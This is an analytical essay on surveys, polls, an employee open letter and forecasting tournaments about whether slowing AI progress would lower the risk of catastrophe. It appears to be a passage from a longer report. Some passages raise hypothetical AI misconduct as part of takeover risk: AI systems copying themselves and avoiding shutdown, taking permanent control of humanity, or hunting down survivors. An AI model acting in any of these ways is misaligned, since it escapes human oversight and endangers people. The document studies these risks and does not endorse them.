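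One problem is that AI Impacts defined safety research broadly. Its examples include making machine learning easier to interpret, proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, reducing bias and studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI, as well as long-term existential risk. A researcher who cares only about biased hiring software could answer "much more" without having extinction in mind. (AI Impacts gave some respondents a version without the example about bias, and the answers hardly differed, but the other broad examples were still there.)

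More research can also replace extra time. Suppose solving alignment would take 12 years with today's researchers, and advanced AI is ten years away. A two-year slowdown would be just enough. But if doubling the number of researchers cut the 12 years to nine, alignment would be solved in time without a slowdown. Someone who expects this should want more safety research because it makes slowing down unnecessary.

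The two options also differ in how much society would give up. Doubling a small research field would take few resources, while slowing all of AI would delay all the benefits people hope to get from it. A researcher who thinks either measure would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point might support doubling the field but oppose the slowdown.

In the survey results, 72% of respondents favour more safety research and at most 37% favour slower progress. If the people who answered each question are typical, at least 35% of researchers want more safety research but don't want slower progress.

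The 70% and 72% are evidence against the very pessimistic view that safety research achieves nothing. Researchers who believed that would expect extra time to help only by giving governments and other institutions longer to act. Most respondents apparently think the research does some good, but AI Impacts didn't ask how much more good it would do with another two years.

### Optimism, and the size of "slower"

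The word "optimistic" covers hopes as well as fears. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and the mean probability was 23% for "extremely good" outcomes and 9% for "extremely bad" ones. A researcher with these expectations may choose "faster" to bring the good outcomes forward, even if she thinks a slower pace would make extinction slightly less likely.

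Researchers who chose "slower" may have been thinking of something other than extinction. AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

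The answers about pace are still some evidence about policy. Respondents were told they could ignore rivalry, so the answers show that about a third of these researchers would welcome slower progress if everyone slowed down together. Fear of losing a race can't be the only reason the rest didn't choose slower progress, unless many of them considered rivalry anyway.

The surveys barely measure how large a slowdown respondents want. If AI progress ran 10% slower for five years and then returned to its present rate, the world would gain six months. If it ran at half speed for those five years, the world would gain two and a half years. Researchers picturing either slowdown could answer "somewhat slower". In the example from the previous section, where alignment takes between 1.6 and 16 years and advanced AI is ten years away, the first slowdown gives a band of about 2 percentage points and the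 second a band of almost 10.

AI Impacts did specify amounts elsewhere in the same questionnaire. To learn what drives AI progress, it asked respondents to imagine that only half as much funding, researcher effort or training data had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much slower progress would have been. A question about preferred pace could also have offered a specific rate, such as half the present one.

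The survey answers don't specify how much slower or faster progress would be, so readers supply their own amounts. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* presented the 2023 results as an undecided verdict on whether AI development needs a pause, with about 35% each for slower and faster progress (the share for faster was 38%). But none of the five answers was a pause. A two-year pause would remove 40% of the progress in a five-year window, so its supporters might have chosen "somewhat slower" or "much slower", as might people who would oppose stopping for even a day.

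## Reading polls on slowing, pausing or halting AI

From 1 to 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews ran an online poll of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Unlike AI Impacts, it offered a pause as an answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that 39.2% of those who answered wanted developers to slow down on frontier systems (the most advanced models in development), 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension and 25.5% wanted the current pace to continue.

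In the Cybernews poll, 55% wanted a slowdown or a suspension, while only about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents chose a slower pace in its 2023 survey, and about as many did in the December 2024 round. Researchers may have become more worried before the Cybernews poll, since Playtech notes that warnings from current and former company staff had revived the debate about losing control of AI. The wording also differs, because AI Impacts asked about progress in all AI projects worldwide and Cybernews asked only about the frontier. A researcher who builds software for reading X-rays might support a slowdown at OpenAI but not in her own field.

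The poll is also too small to support firm conclusions. The percentages are consistent with 102 answers, including 40 for slowing and 16 for suspending. Even with a random sample, the margin of error on the 55% would be about 10 points either way. Playtech doesn't report how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people ignored the invitation.

Only 20% of respondents named misalignment as the biggest risk of the next ten years, while 38% named human misuse and 28% named structural effects such as the concentration of power. At least a third of respondents must therefore have wanted to slow or suspend development while naming something other than misalignment as the biggest risk. They may still think extra time would avert a catastrophe, for instance by letting biologists prepare for AI-designed weapons, but alignment research would do little to prevent that kind of catastrophe.

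### Milder and stronger wording

Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey that asked a milder question, apparently University College London's (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. About 40% of respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. The 40% should include anyone who wants a slowdown, but it may also include people who like the present pace and don't want companies to go faster. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team writes that respondents' answers to an open question about their worries are valuable for showing how researchers see the risks, not for predicting anything.

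Regulation is a more popular proposal, though it needn't slow AI progress. According to AIhub (2025), 475 AI researchers answered a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and The Decoder adds that two-thirds of them were academics. Of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 61% supported regulation as a way to make AI safer. But respondents chose which topics to answer, and the percentages suggest that only about 160 people, a third of the total, chose this one. AAAI (2025) warns about this self-selection in its chapter on robotics, and the warning applies here too, because people who choose to answer questions about safety probably worry about it more than their colleagues do.

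The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, polled American adults about a conditional halt. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Because the poll surveyed the public rather than researchers, we can't tell how much of the difference between the two groups' answers comes from the wording. But the condition makes it easy to agree, because someone who expects proof of safety next year and someone who thinks it will never come can both support the halt. Neither has to estimate how much good a two-year delay would do.

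Only 5% of those adults supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development. Someone who likes fast progress but wants regulation would have had to reject it.

### What the letter's signatures count

*Pacing the Frontier* is a letter from AI company employees, not a poll, though it is often cited alongside these polls. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 in early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Nobody drew a sample of employees, and those who disagreed with the letter had no way to register their disagreement.

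Of the first 1,134 signatures, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The other 96% of staff across the three companies may have disagreed, kept quiet or never seen the letter. Anthropic's chief executive signed it and OpenAI endorsed it, so employees at those two companies were not defying their leadership by signing.

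The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself. Such tools can be worth having even if they will probably never be needed. The Decoder points out that the signers disagree with each other, and the 70 comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* show this clearly. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than an improvised one. Each counts as one signature, although Clyde apparently expects a great deal from slowing down soon and Hadfield expects little from it yet.

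### Why researchers want more time

Interviews show people's reasons better than polls do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies.

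The interviewers asked about AI systems that do AI research, the risks from these systems and possible remedies. They didn't ask whether AI progress should slow down, but many of the answers are relevant to that question. The figures show how many interviewees raised a point, so they don't measure how many agree or disagree with it.

In 17 of the 25 interviews, the researcher worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and that regulation and institutions would lag. This is the interviews' strongest support for a sizeable middle band, because these researchers describe the danger as a shortage of time.

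Safety researchers at the companies describe the same shortage in their own work. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the letter that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and will eventually meet problems that need more time. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google named one such problem, which is that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

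The best reply is that extra time is only useful if people have something to do with it. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter called Nick, who used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wouldn't have changed anything. Nick has since seen how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers, and now thinks six more months might decide the outcome. His estimate of the middle band seems to have risen sharply without any change in how dangerous he thinks AI is. If he is right, the same delay would help far more now than a few years ago.

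Supporters of a slowdown also want time for oversight. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to red lines (fixed limits that trigger a strong response when a company crosses them). One suggested mandatory reporting and monitoring, so that governments can see what is happening and decide as they go. This might provide enough oversight at the present pace if the danger grows gradually. It would work less well if AI systems began to improve themselves within months, because a government could get an alarming report too late to act on it.

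The broadest reason to slow AI is to give institutions time to prepare. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But governments might not use those years well. One interviewee at a leading AI company thought that any fixed threshold they had set earlier would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. If laws can't fit systems that don't exist yet, years of drafting may achieve little. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, responds to a similar concern in her comment on the letter. She agrees that arbitrary thresholds would be harmful, but thinks this is why governments and companies should research and test a framework before a crisis.

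Some signers have a reason that has little to do with gaining time. Jon Wolverton of Google thinks competition forces the companies to keep their work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. If they all slowed down together, each might be more careful, which would make every month of development less dangerous as well as adding months. But this benefit comes from easing the competition, so safety rules that bind every company might achieve it without a slowdown.

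### Why others would not slow down

**Less careful developers could catch up.** Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that company leaders see a race they can't safely slow on their own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they accept that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

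Their answer is a coalition of all countries, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than several well-known models of 2025 needed, and monitor runs above 10²². No careless rival could take the lead if every country complied, but a country that cheated could gain a larger lead than it would have had without the agreement. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone could catch the cheating.

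**Development could continue in secret.** Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep AI systems that can do AI research for internal use. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that rules covering only public models could lead companies to hide their most advanced systems, which would slow access to AI without slowing frontier development.

Scher and colleagues reply that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. They would ban clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored buildings. Better algorithms would weaken this limit by letting developers do more with fewer chips, so they would also restrict some research. Research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips, and one interviewee at a leading company called verification "a nightmare".

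**Hardware could build up for a later jump.** If companies stop training larger models but chip factories keep running, the companies will have far more computing power when the slowdown ends, and could use it to catch up. If a two-year pause leads to a rush that recovers 18 months, the pause has gained only six months, and the 8-point band from the earlier two-year example shrinks to about 2 points. A sudden jump to much stronger systems could also be more dangerous than several small steps.

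The best available answer is to track new chips and limit what their owners can do with them. This works while the limits last. But the chips still exist, so if the agreement collapsed suddenly, the danger of a jump would return. Ending the limits gradually would be safer.

**The benefits would arrive later.** The OpenAI employee Vie McCoy signed the letter, but told followers who favour faster progress that she supports eliminating death and disease and will fight to keep any pause from lasting forever. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their own plan. They would keep today's safe applications available, which would reduce this loss but not remove it. Supporters of a slowdown can also argue that a delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction would eliminate them all, but this offers little comfort to a patient who will die during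 the delay, as in Bostrom's calculation.

**The risk may not be real.** Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects to the survey's speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and says such talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a good defence of the survey, but it doesn't answer his complaint that the survey doesn't specify how extinction would happen.

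Scher and colleagues reply to a milder form of this doubt by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable by the standards people apply to nuclear power. This is a strong argument against someone who accepts the 10% figure but is not concerned by it. It has less force against someone who thinks the true figure is one in ten thousand, because on that estimate no slowdown could be worth much as protection against catastrophe.

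### What each objection implies

People who raise these objections may all give the same answer in a poll, but their objections affect the calculation differently. Some deny that the middle band is large. Others accept that extra time could help but say the slowdown would itself cause a catastrophe, which raises h. The rest object to costs unrelated to catastrophe.

| Objection to a slowdown | What it implies | What would weaken it |
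|---|---|---|
| AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | The band is small | Evidence of a specific way it could happen |
| Progress will be gradual enough for institutions to keep up | The band is small | AI systems that greatly speed up AI research |
| It is too early for extra time to help | The band is small for now | Useful safety experiments on present systems |
| The problem is too hard for a short delay | The band is small for a short delay | A much longer halt |
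| Companies will catch up with stored hardware | The band is smaller and h is larger | Limits on chips that end gradually |
| Less careful developers will take the lead | h is larger | Participation by every leading country |
| Development will continue in secret | The band is smaller and h may be larger | Inspections that work |
| Cures and wealth will arrive later | A cost unrelated to catastrophe | A shorter slowdown |
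| One's own country will lose its lead | A cost unrelated to catastrophe, unless the new leader is less careful | An agreement that preserves the lead |

The people who deny that there is a large band agree on almost nothing else. Van Erven seems to think there is little danger to avert. Nate Soares thinks there is a great deal, but in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls human security measures futile once AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest. If he is right, a short delay would be nearly worthless. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Soares, propose a halt that could last for decades.

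Doubts about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, are weaker evidence of a small band than they seem. Researchers gave technical reasons for such doubts in 16 of the 25 interviews, and 17 interviewees worried that people and institutions would fail to keep up, so at least eight must have done both. They may expect progress to be too slow for an explosion but still too fast for institutions such as parliaments to keep up with.

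Concentration of power could belong in either of two rows. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, signed the letter while warning that many proposals for a slowdown or pause would centralise control of AI in a few hands. If the question is about extinction, a dictatorship would be terrible but would not count as the catastrophe. If the question includes permanent disempowerment, a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count towards h. Respondents have to decide which applies, so two people with the same fear of tyranny could give different estimates of how much a slowdown would reduce the risk.

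Some of the most common objections don't fit in the table because they are about whether a slowdown could happen. A researcher who thinks the United States and China will never agree to one may still believe that an agreement would prevent a catastrophe. If she tells a pollster that she opposes a slowdown, her answer reflects her view of diplomacy. Her doubts become relevant to h if she expects a slowdown to begin and then fail, with the careful companies stopping while the others carry on.

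Support for a slowdown needs to be sorted in the same way, because people can want one for different reasons. In her comment on the letter, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic lists labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment alongside safety. Someone who wants slower progress only for the sake of workers may put nothing in the middle band.

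## Taking risk levels from tournaments and expert panels

People who oppose a slowdown because they think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe rarely give a probability, but forecasters in a tournament have to. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected probabilities of an AI catastrophe in three projects. Each forecaster's middle band can't exceed the probability they gave.

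### How the 2022 tournament worked

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a minimum commitment of three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants therefore had far more time and reason to think than people filling in a questionnaire.

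The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone, so colleagues didn't influence their initial answers. Later they worked in teams, where they compared forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations because it wanted people to persuade each other as well as predict.

Accurate forecasts about the year 2100 are hard to reward because nobody will know the answer for decades, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to collect a prize. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Her score depended on how close she came to the others' actual forecasts. A forecaster who puts a risk at 10% but correctly guesses that the typical superforecaster will say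 2% scores well.

There is some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also make accurate short-range forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says it is unclear whether this is also true of long-range forecasts.

### What the participants predicted

In XPT, a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests might not qualify, because by his figures each killed about 20% of the world's people but took decades. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

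The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together, and Hadshar gives those for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

(The experts in the AI rows are about 30 AI specialists, while those in the other rows come from all fields, so subtracting one row from another doesn't give the risk from everything except AI.)

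Only the AI rows put a ceiling on how much risk slower AI progress could remove. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI, and slower AI progress would leave most of that nuclear danger in place. For extinction, though, they put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. One possible reason, Alexander suggests, is that an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors.

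Most of the predicted risk is also decades away. The median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2050, so more than half of the 12% falls in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' figures, 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, follow the same pattern. A slowdown in the late 2020s could reduce this later risk only if its effects lasted, for instance if researchers learned something about alignment that still applied to AI systems in 2070.

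### What these medians can and can't limit

The average band can exceed the median risk, although the median band can't. If 80 of 88 superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38% and the other eight put it at 50%, the median would be 0.38% but the average would be 4.9%. If those eight thought a slowdown would halve the risk, the group's average band would be more than two percentage points, about six times the median risk. XPT's published medians therefore limit a typical forecaster's band but not the group's average band.

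One could try to improve on the medians by using only the forecasts of participants with the best reciprocal scores. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole, and the risk of extinction at 0.24%. Across the tournament, superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while both groups predicted the experts' forecasts equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Predicting the opinions of people you know is a different skill from predicting the future, so these scores are weak evidence for lowering the experts' ceiling from 12% to 3%.

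Forecasters whose estimates imply a low ceiling may still consider the problem important. The institute asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks to humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar attributes the difference to their seeing AI as underfunded at the time. If so, they presumably thought that more work would reduce the risk. That doesn't show that they wanted more time, and neither does the support for safety research in AI Impacts' surveys.

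### The reasons behind the numbers

The teams' written arguments show how two people can give the same risk of catastrophe but different risks of extinction. Many participants who gave low numbers argued that killing everyone would be difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from the effort of reaching them. That is a reason to expect a low risk of extinction at any pace of AI progress, but it has less bearing on an event that kills 10% of humanity, since most of those killed could live in cities.

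Others expected society to respond in time. They argued that governments would regulate AI successfully, that people would refuse to hand over critical systems, or that the growing field of AI safety would keep up. Their risk estimates were low because they expected this response, so faster progress could raise them considerably.

On the worried side, some teams argued that safety research was falling behind AI development, which is the clearest case of a danger that extra time could reduce. Others said that AI developers don't share humanity's interests, a problem that slower progress alone would do little to fix.

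### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had months to discuss the evidence and financial reasons to be persuasive. They consider this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views when there was little chance that an embarrassing result would correct them. Consistent with this second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

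The format may also have been at fault. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, according to his account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, described slow replies, hastily written notes and teammates they knew little about beyond an anonymous username.

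The timing was also unlucky, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, and most had not changed their minds. Alexander doubts that the news should have moved them much, because it was mainly evidence that powerful AI might arrive sooner, and most participants already expected it by 2100. An earlier arrival would leave less time for alignment research, but he would be surprised if people who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% were thinking in those terms. He is guessing at their views as an outsider, but if he is right, the low-risk forecasters have small bands partly because their ceiling is low and partly because they don't see the danger as a shortage of time.

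### The concerned and the sceptical

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, AI. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group, all of whom were experts. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

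The institute asked them about an "existential catastrophe", which it defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The concerned group began with a median forecast of 25% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%. The sceptics went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

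Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap of about 20 points, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute therefore had the participants look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations and not just theoretical arguments, and the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one.

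Even so, the institute expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one point. For the pair of participants it treated as typical, the expected gap shrank from 22.7 points to 21.5.

We can learn more about the value of time from the questions each group preferred. The concerned participants mostly chose questions about alignment and alignment research. This suggests they thought the danger depended heavily on how that research went, so they might see extra years of it as valuable. The sceptics were more interested in questions about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, whose answers would show them whether there was a danger at all.

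Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Their estimates evidently depend on how they expect society to respond. If that response includes slowing AI down, the estimates are too low to serve as ceilings on how much risk slowing could remove.

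### Disagreement about when

The two groups gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities, which might seem central to the argument. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

They also came much closer together when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harm. The outcomes were extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics' figure is about 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group's figure is only double its own estimate.

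Timing is one likely explanation. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Not everyone regarded this displacement as a bad outcome. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

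Such different dates would produce very different bands even if both groups agreed on how hard the preparation is. Suppose they both think it could take anywhere from one year to 1,000, with the probability spread evenly on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic scale. Suppose also that the preparation has to be complete by the time AI displaces humans. In 2023 the concerned group would have had 22 years left and the sceptics 427. The chance that a two-year slowdown makes the difference is then:

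concerned: log(24/22) / log(1,000) = 1.3%

sceptical: log(429/427) / log(1,000) = 0.07%

The same slowdown is worth about 19 times as much to the concerned group as to the sceptics. Two more years matter little to a sceptic who already expects to have four centuries.

Timing can't be the whole explanation. The institute extended the period and widened the list of harms at once, so we can't tell how much of the sceptics' rise to 30% came from each change. A sceptic might think that AI will probably make people miserable one day and still consider extinction almost impossible. The institute lists three other sources of disagreement: how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

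The 2100 deadline can also make a slowdown look more or less effective than it is. If a catastrophe would happen in 2098 and a five-year delay moves it to 2103, a forecaster who answers "by 2100" has to count it as avoided, although the slowdown has only postponed it. The sceptics expect most of the danger to come after 2100, so a slowdown could lower their 0.12% risk by at most 0.12 percentage points this century, and that figure leaves out any risk it might reduce later.

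### A larger panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's most recent project. It is a three-year project that began in the summer of 2025, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists.

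LEAP can ask the same people the same question again, which shows whether individuals have changed their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated for a second time how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Between two separate surveys, a rise like this could come from different people answering.

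In its ninth survey, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than 10% of the world's population, and then how likely it was that one directly caused by AI would. The Greek news site Insider.gr, drawing on Bloomberg, reports the median answers to the AI question. The table compares them with the answers to XPT's very similar question. Neither question specified a pace of AI progress.

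| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT's AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP's experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT's superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP's superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' ceiling for 2100 is less than half what it was in 2022, but LEAP's experts are a different and broader group than XPT's, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. XPT's organisers looked for people who had studied existential risk, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes its report as saying that about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. An economist who joined LEAP to forecast productivity may never have thought much about extinction.

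The superforecasters' estimates for 2100 have barely changed. Their estimate for 2030 is ten times higher than before, even though the newer forecast covers less than five years instead of eight. They seem to think the danger is closer but not much greater overall. This matters for a slowdown that starts soon, because it could only help with catastrophes that haven't happened yet. But the 2030 estimate is still only 0.1%, which leaves very little risk for a slowdown to remove by then.

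LEAP's experts give low risk estimates even though they generally expect AI to become powerful. In the survey just before this one, the median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If all of the experts' 5% risk came from futures with such a system, the risk within those futures would be only about 6%. (This figure is rough because it combines medians from two surveys.) They apparently expect powerful AI to go well, or at least not to kill hundreds of millions of people. They may think alignment is easy, or they may trust institutions to keep up, and the pace of progress would matter much only in the second case.

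"Directly caused by AI" is also open to interpretation. Insider.gr reports that forecasters mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation triggered by AI and a rogue AI system. One forecaster thought that deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. Suppose a government starts a nuclear war after an AI system wrongly reports an attack. Some forecasters might count that as directly caused by AI, while others might leave it out as human error. An estimate that leaves it out is too low to serve as a ceiling on the risk that slower progress could reduce, because slower progress might have given engineers time to find the fault.

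### The people closest to the problem

Leaders in AI safety give much higher numbers. In a survey of 59 of them in February 2026, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

The mean is so far above the median that the more worried half must have answered at least 43% on average. The leaders' average ceiling is 34 points, nearly twice the 18 points that AI Impacts' researchers gave in December 2024. But the leaders' average band isn't necessarily larger, because some of them probably expect disaster at any speed that governments would accept, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

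These leaders have thought about the subject far longer than most forecasters, but self-selection may explain part of the gap, since many safety specialists were already worried when they entered the field.

### The ceilings side by side

The last column gives the maximum size of the median respondent's band, in percentage points, if their answer describes the risk at the current pace of AI progress.

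| Group | Event | Deadline | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 2100 | 25 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | 10 |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20 |
| Sceptical participants, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12 |
| XPT's AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3 |
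| XPT's superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38 |
| XPT's AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 12 |
| XPT's superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 2.13 |
| LEAP's experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | 5 |
| LEAP's superforecasters, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | 2.4 |

In both XPT and LEAP, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, so their ceilings are comparable within each study. Comparing superforecasters across the two studies is also reasonable, with some allowance for the word "directly" in LEAP's question, but comparing experts across them is mostly a comparison of two kinds of expert.

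The concerned and sceptical participants also answered identical questions, but the institute chose them because they disagreed. Their answers of 20 points and 0.12 points therefore show how far apart thoughtful people can be, not what AI experts or superforecasters think in general. The average, about 10 points, would not represent anyone's view in either group.

The safety leaders' 25 points and the XPT experts' 3 points for extinction measure different things, because AI could take permanent control and leave everyone alive. None of the Forecasting Research Institute's definitions here would count such a takeover as extinction or collapse, and it would count as a catastrophe only if enough people died. One reader of the institute's summary of the 2023 project thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. For someone with that view, a ceiling of 25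 points could fall to 5 if the question were about extinction instead of extremely bad outcomes.

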